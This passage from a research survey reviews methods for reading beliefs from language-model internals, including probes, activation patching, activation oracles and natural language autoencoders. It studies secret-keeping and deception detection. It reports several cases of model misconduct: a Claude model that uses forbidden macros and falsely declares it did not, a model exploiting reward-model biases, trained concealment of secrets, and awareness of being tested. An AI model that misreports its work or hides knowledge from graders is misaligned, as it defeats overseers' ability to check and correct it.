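A claim from a reliable source moved the models further than one from Reddit, as it should if they were weighing evidence. The last two rows are harder to explain this way. An instruction to defer to the user contains no evidence about France, so it should change the reporting rule without changing the belief. The measure moved anyway, so it probably partly reflects the answer the model is preparing to give.

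To test steering, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found activations that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. They added these at regular intervals during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. They counted a success whenever the model's relative preference between the two answers shifted in the intended direction, even if its answer stayed the same, so chance would give 50%. On factual questions, strengthening the wrong answer succeeded 85.4% of the time for Gemma and 75.5% for Llama, while strengthening the right one succeeded 66.7% of the time for Gemma and 83.3% for Llama. On a second task, identifying what an ambiguous pronoun referred to, the rates ranged from 67.3% to 82.6%.

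These representations therefore influence the choice. But adding a representation of New York could make "New York" a more likely answer without changing what the model believes about France.

The researchers also tested whether the models could detect these states in themselves. They showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to an answer's internal dominance, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label more. The models labelled 42% to 54% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers inserted a representation of the wrong answer into Gemma without changing the text, Gemma gave that answer the highest label on 47% of questions, up from 17%. A model needs some access of this kind to its internal states to report them honestly, but the accuracy was modest and Llama barely beat chance on the pronouns.

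### Copying activations from another run

*Activation patching* is a stronger test. Researchers run the model on two inputs and replace some of the activations in the first run with those from the second. The network itself produced the inserted values, so researchers don't have to choose a direction or decide how far to shift the activations along it.

Patching shows where the network holds information that affects the answer, but not what that information is. Suppose a model is processing a question about France, and replacing one layer's activations with those from a question about Italy changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The copied activations might represent the country, the city or just the next word to write. To tell these apart, researchers need pairs of inputs for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer.

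### Testing a whole algorithm

*Causal abstraction* tests every step of a hypothesised algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a causal model and match each of its variables to some part of the network. They then make the same change to a variable and its matching part, and compare the causal model's answer with the network's.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects in the first pair, compare those in the second, then check whether the two results agree.

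A tiny network adapted from their example takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. One group of units measures the difference in the first pair, *d*₁ = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, and another group measures the difference in the second, *d*₂ = |*x*₃ − *x*₄|. The rest of the network calculates

score = |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂)

and answers "yes" if the score is zero or less. To test whether the first group of units really holds the result of the first comparison, researchers can replace its value with the one from another input. This is an *interchange intervention*.

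| Run | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Other input: 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | Yes |
| Original input, with *d*₁ from the other | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |

The algorithm makes the same prediction, answering no when given "different" for the first pair and "same" for the second. Neither input produces that answer by itself, so this result is much more informative than one that reproduced the other input's answer.

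*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If they agree on 72 of 80 swaps, the accuracy is 90%. On a yes-or-no task, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance.

The swaps can also rule out other algorithms that give the same answers. When each object is 0 or 1, comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth gives the right answer for all 16 possible inputs. But if the first group of units held the result of comparing the first and third objects, the swap in the table would have left the answer at "yes".

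Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units, so *distributed alignment search* applies a transformation to the activations, such as a rotation, and then swaps some of the resulting numbers. Researchers train the transformation to make the swaps have the predicted effects, while keeping the network itself fixed. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the task with two pairs matched the obvious algorithm, but only after a rotation.

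### How Llama tracks what Bob and Carla believe

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied causal abstraction to Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container, such as Bob filling a bottle with beer and then Carla filling a cup with coffee. They asked the model what one character believed a container held, and told it to answer "unknown" if the character couldn't know. The model was right 95.7% of the time when neither character could see the other, and 99% when the story specified who could see whom. They kept only stories that the model answered correctly, and used 80 pairs for each intervention.

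They proposed that the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, then finds the answer with a *lookback*. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a label. It stores one, the *address*, beside information it may need later, and puts the other, the *pointer*, at the place in the text where it needs that information. There, it finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the information stored beside it. Similarly, a library puts the same number on a catalogue card and on the spine of the book.

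If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model performs two lookbacks:

1. "Carla" and "cup" have the labels "second character" and "second container". The network finds the place in the story where these labels occur together and retrieves the label "second drink".
2. It uses "second drink" as a pointer, finds the matching address and retrieves "coffee".

To test the second lookback, the researchers paired this story with one in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last position of the prompt from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. The answer should change to "tea" if the layer held the drink itself, and to "beer" if it held only the pointer, because the pointer in the tea story is "first drink" and the first drink in the coffee story is beer.

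Both predictions were correct. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer" nearly 100% of the time, and patching after layer 56 changed it to "tea" just as reliably. The "beer" result is especially convincing because neither story would normally produce that answer. Of the 8,192 activation dimensions, changing only 20 for the pointer and 33 for the drink was enough to produce these effects.

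Another experiment changed the labels on the characters and containers. If Llama uses the algorithm, this change alone should have no effect, because the pointer and the address both change and still match. Changing the labels while holding the address fixed should make the pointer lead to the other drink. Llama behaved as predicted in both cases. The second intervention worked in layers 20 to 34, which suggests that the network stores the original labels there.

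When one character can see the other, another lookback seems to retrieve information about what the observed character did. Patching the sentence about who could see whom worked between layers 10 and 23, and patching the later words worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers had to patch both, which is what we would expect if a pointer had to match an address. They could not establish exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

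The same interventions on whole activations gave similar results in the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Tests on another set of stories, BigToM, also gave preliminary evidence of the mechanism, but the network stored the labels in different parts of the activations there.

This is some of the best causal evidence about how a model handles beliefs, but the beliefs are Bob's and Carla's, not the model's own. An evaluation simulator would need a similar mechanism to work out what its evaluator could see.

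### Right answer, wrong mechanism

An intervention can push a network into a state it never normally enters. Suppose a layer's activations always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods, including distributed alignment search, move activations away from their natural range in this way. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use and that happens to produce the expected answer.

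In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how often such pathways could fool researchers. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. In a task about gendered pronouns, distributed alignment search still found the pathways. When the pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, they produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the search's successes.

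Measuring how far the changed activations were from natural ones did not detect these false successes. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than guessing. A better check was to rerun the model while holding later neurons within their normal ranges and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This check detected the false successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons had left those ranges. When only the combination of values was unusual, the AUC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

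The problem was much rarer in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a task of matching verbs to subjects, but only when the researchers barred the search from using the genuine signal.

An intervention can mislead even if it uses only pathways that are normally active. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first encodes the subject's gender, which the model doesn't use when choosing a verb. The model writes "are" if the second number is above zero and "is" otherwise. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), so the model correctly writes "is" after both.

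Now suppose researchers swap the average of the two numbers, which is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. Giving the man's sentence the woman's average adds 2 to both numbers, producing (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The reverse swap produces (0, −3), and the model writes "is". The experiment seems to confirm that the model uses plural verbs for women, although it never does so.

Sutter and colleagues found a parasite feature for this absurd rule in a real language model, Pythia-1B. They also found one for a much more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by keeping track of whether to carry a one. Changing the supposed carry altered the sums as predicted. But removing the two dimensions involved only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, so its addition hardly seemed to depend on them.

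### When almost any algorithm fits

Several algorithms can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that more than one algorithm could match the same network, and that a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

The problem becomes extreme if researchers allow any reversible transformation of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such transformations can perfectly match almost any algorithm for a task to almost any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer can lead to every possible answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.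 Roughly, because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough transformation can supply any variable the algorithm needs and link it to the answer the algorithm predicts.

In experiments, researchers found the match even in networks that couldn't do the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible transformation, language models with random parameters reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, because the transformation had in effect learned the task itself.

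Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but argue that causal abstraction is still useful. They say that even a contrived match lets researchers control the network's answers, though it explains little, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. Sutter and colleagues' test on random language models supports this reply, since a flexible transformation had low accuracy on names that it had not seen in training.

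Another reply is to allow only simple transformations, such as rotations, on the assumption that networks store most variables in a simple form. This rules out the most contrived matches, but not the example of the man and the woman, which needs only a rotation. Researchers also still disagree somewhat about which matches are contrived. Makelov and colleagues earlier objected to interventions that exploit directions that don't affect later layers. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions.

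The lookback study is less vulnerable to these objections than most. Its main results came from copying whole activations, with no trained transformation that could have learned the task. The algorithm also predicted an answer that the model would not have given for either story alone. But the activations were copied into a context they didn't come from, so they may have changed the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

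### What a causal account of a belief must show

Geiger and colleagues suggest that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. These conditions overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief. For the belief that a patient has kidney disease, they lead to three requirements that researchers can test:

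- **The state responds to evidence.** Worse test results should strengthen it, and misleading results should make it wrong. A different audience or an instruction to defer to the user should leave it unchanged. It should also respond to evidence hidden from the evaluator, because otherwise it may represent the evaluator's verdict.
- **The model uses it across tasks.** The same state should affect the diagnosis, the decision to screen the patient and a bet on the result. The lookback study provides only limited evidence of this kind, since the network stored its labels differently in the two sets of stories.
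- **Changing it changes the answers as predicted.** Lowering the believed probability from 40% to 4% should stop the model from recommending screening at a 10% threshold, but not at a 2% threshold. If researchers have told the model to say the opposite of what it believes, the same change should make it more likely to call the patient ill. A direction that merely favours the word "no" would fail that test. The predictions should also hold for patients whose cases the researchers did not use to find the state, and removing the state should make the model's answers worse.

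## Both routes tried on models with known secrets

Suppose a model says that a patient is healthy, but a probe suggests that it believes the patient is ill. Researchers can't look up the model's belief to see whether the answer or the probe reflects it. They can avoid this problem by training a model to keep a secret they chose, then checking whether a method finds it.

### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

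A deception detector is a method that predicts when an AI system is deliberately misleading someone. To test one, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples.

One problem is that apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This avoided the penalty, but the model may have learned only a habit of harsher wording.

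The model may also be *playing a role*. In one example from Ren and colleagues' lying benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, the newer and larger ones rated most of the benchmark's prompts implausible. Some of the lies that Ren and colleagues counted may therefore have been fiction, although the question itself could have made the models more likely to rate the prompts implausible.

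Finally, a prompt may *change the model's belief*. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, they found it very hard to convince it that it wasn't. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters from the lying benchmark. If Gemini believed that it was Qwen, it was being honest when it said so.

A detector might work despite these problems, but nobody could show that it did. Labelling examples by the model's written reasoning would help when the model states its intention to deceive, but it would count any deception the model never wrote down as honest.

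Fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so researchers who try to plant a belief still have to check whether the model holds it. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, they can't check by asking. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts, so that researchers can use its other behaviour to confirm that it holds them.

### A word the model must not say

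In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, each with its own secret word. The training conversations contained only hints and wrong guesses, so each model had to infer its word. Each model also learned never to confirm a correct guess.

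The researchers looked for the words in the models' text and in their activations. They searched the activations with two existing tools. The *logit lens* takes the network's final step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next word, and applies it to an earlier layer. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations into a small number of features from a large dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

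| Method | What it uses | At least one success in ten attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Text | 0% | 0% |
| Asking in ways designed to overcome the refusal | Text | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Having the model complete a text, before a game | Text | 15% | 2% |
| Having the model complete a text, during a game | Text | 70% | 57.5% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | Text | 95% | 54.5% |
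| Logit lens, one guess | Activations | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | Activations | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | Activations | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | Activations | 55% | 35% |

The internal methods found words that the models refused to reveal, which shows that the activations contained them. But another model could usually work out the word from the models' hints alone. A model concealing a theft would have no reason to give hints, so the researchers give that result little weight. The internal methods also did much better with five guesses per attempt.

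### Three secrets and a weaker auditor

A larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), used three kinds of secret:

- **A secret word.** Gemma 2 9B again gave hints about a word that it would not say.
- **A coded instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B received an ordinary question along with an encoded instruction, such as to reply in Polish. It followed the instruction but would not reveal it.
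- **The user's gender.** Gemma 2 9B gave advice on subjects such as health that suited a woman, or in another version a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, they asked the first model to give hints about any word it liked, to see whether it would choose its secret word. The models did about as well on such tests as models that had not been trained on the secret but had it in their prompt.

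A smaller model then acted as auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and had one guess, or five for the coded instruction. On ordinary questions, the auditor did better in most cases when it saw words or features extracted from the activations. The same kind of information from a model without the secret generally didn't help, so the improvement came from the secret.

The results differed when the questions asked for the secret directly. Methods that used only text succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The internal methods also helped the auditor, but less. Almost nothing worked well for the secret word, partly because training had strongly suppressed that English word.

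The most successful text methods had the model complete a passage instead of answering a question as the assistant. One of them relied on the idea that the model had learned to keep its secret as part of the assistant's character and might not do so when writing someone else's words.

Cywiński and colleagues say the internal results were weaker because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, just as a person can refuse to give out a password without thinking of it. While the model refuses, the secret may be stored in its parameters but absent from its activations. Anyone reading activations therefore has to choose a moment when the model needs the belief, such as when it gives advice that depends on the user's gender.

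### Decoders that answer questions about activations

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. A *decoder* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them or answers questions about them in words.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how an early method, LatentQA, trains a decoder. The researchers give the target model a prompt that creates a known property, such as one telling it to talk like a pirate, and record the activations. Another language model writes a question about that property, along with the answer. The researchers then fine-tune the decoder to give that answer when it receives the activations and the question.

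*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were LatentQA's questions about a prompt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive or a statement was true. The rest asked for the words just before or after the point where the researchers had recorded the activations.

An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder characters, and the researchers add one recorded activation at each placeholder. If *h* is the oracle's own activation there and *v* is the recorded one, the result is

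*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

where |*h*| is the length of *h*. This scales the recorded activation to the same length as the oracle's own. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 20), for example, *v* becomes (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9).

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models, although the oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. With a single question, an oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles also matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three secrets. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.

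In another test, the researchers trained models on the tastes and backgrounds of 100 fictional people. They then recorded activations while a model read only "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned. The oracles had no training in expressing uncertainty and often guessed.

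### A decoder also has to generalise

To train a decoder, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, and they usually get those answers from the text the target model was reading. A decoder might therefore learn to reconstruct that text and answer as any reader would, instead of reporting what the target model had concluded. Both kinds of decoder would do equally well in training, as would an honest reporter and an evaluation simulator. The decoders' answers would differ only when the target model had worked out something that an ordinary reader would miss.

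Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate decoders, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama decoder trained with LatentQA's method got 64% right on average, and the same Llama model also got 64% when it had only the text and no activations. Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, did better with the text alone (68%) than as a decoder (61%).

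The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama given only these reconstructions again averaged about 64%. The activations therefore contained enough of the original text to explain the decoder's success, although this doesn't prove that the decoder relied on that text. In a further experiment, where the decoder and the target model had different factual knowledge, the decoder often answered from its own knowledge, even when the target model lacked it.

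Activation Oracles have similar problems on more realistic tasks. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3 32B logic puzzles, some of which lacked information needed to solve them. They inserted identical words into its reasoning about a complete puzzle and an incomplete one, then asked the oracle whether the model thought something was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases, so it was apparently responding to the inserted words. About half of its answers to another set of questions were too vague to be useful, and specific answers could be badly wrong. During a problem about arranging plates, the oracle reported that the model was thinking about the letters in "BANANA".

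In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training questions to discourage this. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores zero.

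Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle could have useful information even when its answers seemed worthless. In a test for sycophancy, the original oracle usually said "No" and was right only half the time, but its probabilities gave an AUC of 0.83. Its threshold between "Yes" and "No" was badly set, the same kind of problem that Villuri and colleagues found. A bad threshold can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Jakkli and colleagues measured AUCs of only about 0.55 to 0.60 for sycophancy.

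Agreement between repeated answers can help identify guesses. In the improved study, an oracle's individual answers about the secret word were right 46.6% of the time. The researchers kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right.

A decoder built from the target model may also fail to reveal its secrets. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle made from a copy of a secret-keeping model rarely recovered that model's own secret word. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by starting from a model without the secret. But if a model acquired a secret during its original training, developers might not have a copy without it.

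### Decoders that train without labelled answers

A *natural language autoencoder* learns to describe activations without needing anyone to supply correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

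average of |*h* − reconstruction from *z*|²

A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to reconstruct. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the question put to an oracle selects what it says about an activation. An autoencoder is asked no question, so its mention of deception is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about deception.

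The training does not reward true descriptions directly. The researchers started by having the first model imitate summaries written by Claude, because without this step some early versions wrote gibberish that still allowed a good reconstruction. The finished versions often invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes were more reliable, and so were claims that recurred at several points in the text.

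Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited a reward model's biases, as did the Llama model that Dietz and colleagues used to test their honest reporter. An automated investigator had to discover that the Haiku model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. With the method's autoencoder, the investigator could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

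The autoencoder had started as a copy of the secretive model, so its parameters already contained knowledge of the fictional study that had taught the model about the biases. Some of its descriptions could have come from that knowledge instead of from the activations. The result also depended on the layer, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer named individual biases but did not connect them with reward models.

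### Combining text and internals in model assessments

In the assessments of new models that Anthropic described in 2026, researchers read the models' internals as well as testing their behaviour. In one automated test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

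The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. A separate method, which estimates how features in the network affect the answer, also indicated that the model had relied mainly on its own calculation.

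Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. According to the autoencoder, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and saw the line as a way to mislead them. None of this thinking appeared in what the model wrote. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers now commonly use the method in pre-release audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they used it to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

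The researchers have no record of what the model believed to check these readings against, so they tested whether the readings change as a belief should. They compared 16 sets of evaluations with real use. In ten of the sets, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never said so. Only two of 50 transcripts of real coding work showed the same sign, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic reduced the readings or left them unchanged.

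They also tried changing a belief. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's descriptions and turned both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two sets of activations made it give odd numbers much more often. This is good causal evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

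The model's own words were sometimes more informative than the internal readings. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, statements that it was being tested appeared more often in its responses than in the internal readings. The researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long response and may have missed the relevant ones.

### The trade-offs

| | Training for honesty | Probe | Decoder |
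|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The ability to train the model | The model's activations | The model's activations and usually a copy of the model |
| Labels needed | Correct answers, or a judge that can recognise an honest report | Statements known to be true or false | Questions with known answers, or none for an autoencoder |
| Main assumption | Honesty carries over to questions nobody can check | The same direction marks truth on new subjects | The ability to describe familiar activations carries over to unfamiliar ones |
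| Typical failure | The model gives the answer its evaluator would accept | The probe detects something else that goes along with truth | The decoder guesses from the text or from its own knowledge |
| Is failure visible? | Rarely, because the answer may look honest | Rarely, because the probe gives a confident number either way | Sometimes, when a claim contradicts the text |
| Cost | A training run, then the cost of an ordinary answer | Very low | Hours to days of training, then a generated answer for each reading |
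| Does it change the model? | Yes, unless the training is confined to a removable adapter | No | No |

The entries in the last row are true only while developers use internal readings just to observe the model, because training a model against a reading can make that reading unreliable.

The computation each method requires limits how widely developers can use it. A probe can check every word a model writes, whereas an autoencoder produces around 500 tokens to describe a single activation. Anthropic's researchers found it impractical to describe every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Developers could use methods that need little computation to find suspicious passages, then use decoders to form hypotheses about what is happening in them.

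### How far a planted secret resembles a belief

The secret-keeping models resemble a model hiding its beliefs in that they use the secret in their answers, deny having it, and, in two of the three cases, had to infer it from examples. The secret about the user's gender is closest to an ordinary belief, because it is a claim about the world that affects advice on many subjects. But the model may have learned only to give advice suited to women. Telling it that the user is a man and checking whether its advice changes would help show whether it has a belief that responds to evidence. The secret word is more like an instruction about what to describe.

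Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find in the activations, because training a model on a narrow subject can leave a trace in them whatever the model is doing. For an earlier draft of their larger study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models only on material about those models' secrets, which made the internal methods unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They later added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles could detect a faint steering direction before it visibly affected the text. This may also help explain why oracles do better on specially trained models than on ordinary ones.

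The secrets may also be unusually easy to extract through text. The models learned to keep them during one fairly short round of training, mainly on the assistant's replies. A model that had its own reasons for secrecy might keep its secret even when writing as someone other than the assistant. Both kinds of method may therefore work less well on beliefs that a model forms by itself, and the scores don't show which kind would be affected more.

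Researchers can occasionally check a belief that nobody meant to plant. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model believed the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. The discovery supported the autoencoder's reading, although the model was not hiding the belief.

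## Whether a pretrained model contains one holder of beliefs

The methods described so far treat each network as if it held a single set of beliefs. That seems reasonable for a model that researchers have trained to keep one secret word. It is less obviously reasonable for a pretrained model, which has learned to continue the writing of many people who disagree. Such a model may write that sugar makes children hyperactive when it continues a worried parent's post, and that this is a myth when it continues a paediatrician's article. Both continuations could be good predictions, and neither shows what the model itself believes about sugar, or whether it believes anything.

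### Estimating who wrote a text

To predict a text well, a model has to take account of things the text doesn't state, such as who wrote it. If there are several kinds of author, the ideal prediction is

Pr(next words | text) = Σ Pr(author | text) × Pr(next words | author, text)

where the sum runs over the kinds of author. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a parent or a paediatrician, and that 80% of the parents but only 10% of the paediatricians would go on to blame sugar. The probability that the text will blame sugar is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

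Now the author uses a medical term that 60% of the paediatricians but only 10% of the parents would use. The probability that the author is a paediatrician rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or about 0.86, and the probability that the text will blame sugar falls to about 0.2. The term is strong evidence about the author but no evidence about sugar, so neither 0.45 nor 0.2 is a belief about sugar. A network could make these predictions with or without a belief about sugar.

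Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, discuss the hypothesis that pretrained models implicitly track probabilities about who the speaker is, and that fine-tuning changes these probabilities much as new evidence would. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and the model also began to say that the United States has 38 states. The country had 38 states for part of the nineteenth century, so the training may have raised the probability that the speaker lived then.

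This evidence is indirect, since a network might give the same answers without storing a probability for each kind of author. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version of the hypothesis, that fine-tuning only updates these probabilities, is somewhat too strong.

### Nothing but simulations

In an online discussion of the contrast-consistent search results, one reader argued that a base model contains only simulations of the processes by which people produce text. Such a process might be one author, an author with an editor, the many contributors to a Wikipedia page, or a fictional character. On this view, each simulation has its own apparent beliefs, but none of them are the model's, so there is no secret knowledge to find. The closest thing would be a pooled estimate, the view best supported by all the text the model was trained on. The reader guessed that the middle layers might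 compute this estimate and later layers might adjust it to fit the author being simulated.

Farquhar broadly agreed that base models mostly contain simulations at a human level, but did not find this very reassuring, because the main concern is agents that developers build from such models.

If this view is right, the model has no belief of its own for honesty training to uncover. The training can only make the model more likely to simulate honest speakers, who can still be mistaken. A simulated guard who had seen only the perfect fake would sincerely report that the diamond was safe. Reading the internals would recover the opinions of simulated speakers or, at best, the pooled estimate. That estimate might be more accurate than any one author's, but it could easily be wrong about something that had fooled everyone.

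### The missing cookies

Another participant replied that predicting people well requires a model of reality as well as a model of their opinions. Suppose a mother bakes cookies and the father eats them all without the children knowing. The children say they want some and go into the kitchen expecting cookies, but a good predictor should continue the story with an empty plate. It therefore has to keep track of what is in the kitchen separately from what the children believe.

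A language model can probably learn one picture of reality more simply than many, treating everything else as a small departure from it. Even fantasy stories change only a few rules, and in most of them water is still wet and fire still burns. This is a reason to doubt the sceptical view that the model only tracks what the storyteller believes, since it would then need a separate picture of reality for every kind of storyteller and every story within a story.

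Text also records many things that its authors did not choose, such as measurements and match results. To predict these, a model needs to know about the world as well as about writers. With enough such evidence, a large model might learn something that no author had noticed.

This is a good argument that a network's many characters draw on a shared model of the world, but a weaker one that the network has a definite belief about every disputed claim. The story states outright that the cookies are gone, whereas a well-concealed theft may leave few traces in any text. The first reader also pointed out that much of what a model knows applies only in some contexts, such as the rules about vampires. The network may store those rules in much the same way as facts about physics.

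A shared model of the world could be a set of beliefs even if the language model used it only to simulate people. A shared state that tracked how likely a claim is and helped cause what the language model says and does would be a belief, even if it belonged to no particular character.

Researchers reading the internals could then look for a state that responds to evidence and stays the same whichever character is speaking. Honesty training would need to connect the assistant's answers to that state, just as the direct translator connects its answers to the predictor's information about the vault.

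### Many simulated knowers

Even if a model has its own beliefs, researchers might mistake another entity's beliefs for the model's. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more sophisticated searches for knowledge will still find simulations of what other entities know.

They reason that a capable system needs to predict people and other AI systems, so it has to represent what those people and systems know. It may represent their knowledge in much the same way as its own. A network can store many more features than it has dimensions, so it could contain a huge number of these simulated knowers, and some might become active only in response to a particular prompt. Researchers therefore could not simply list the candidates and check each one.

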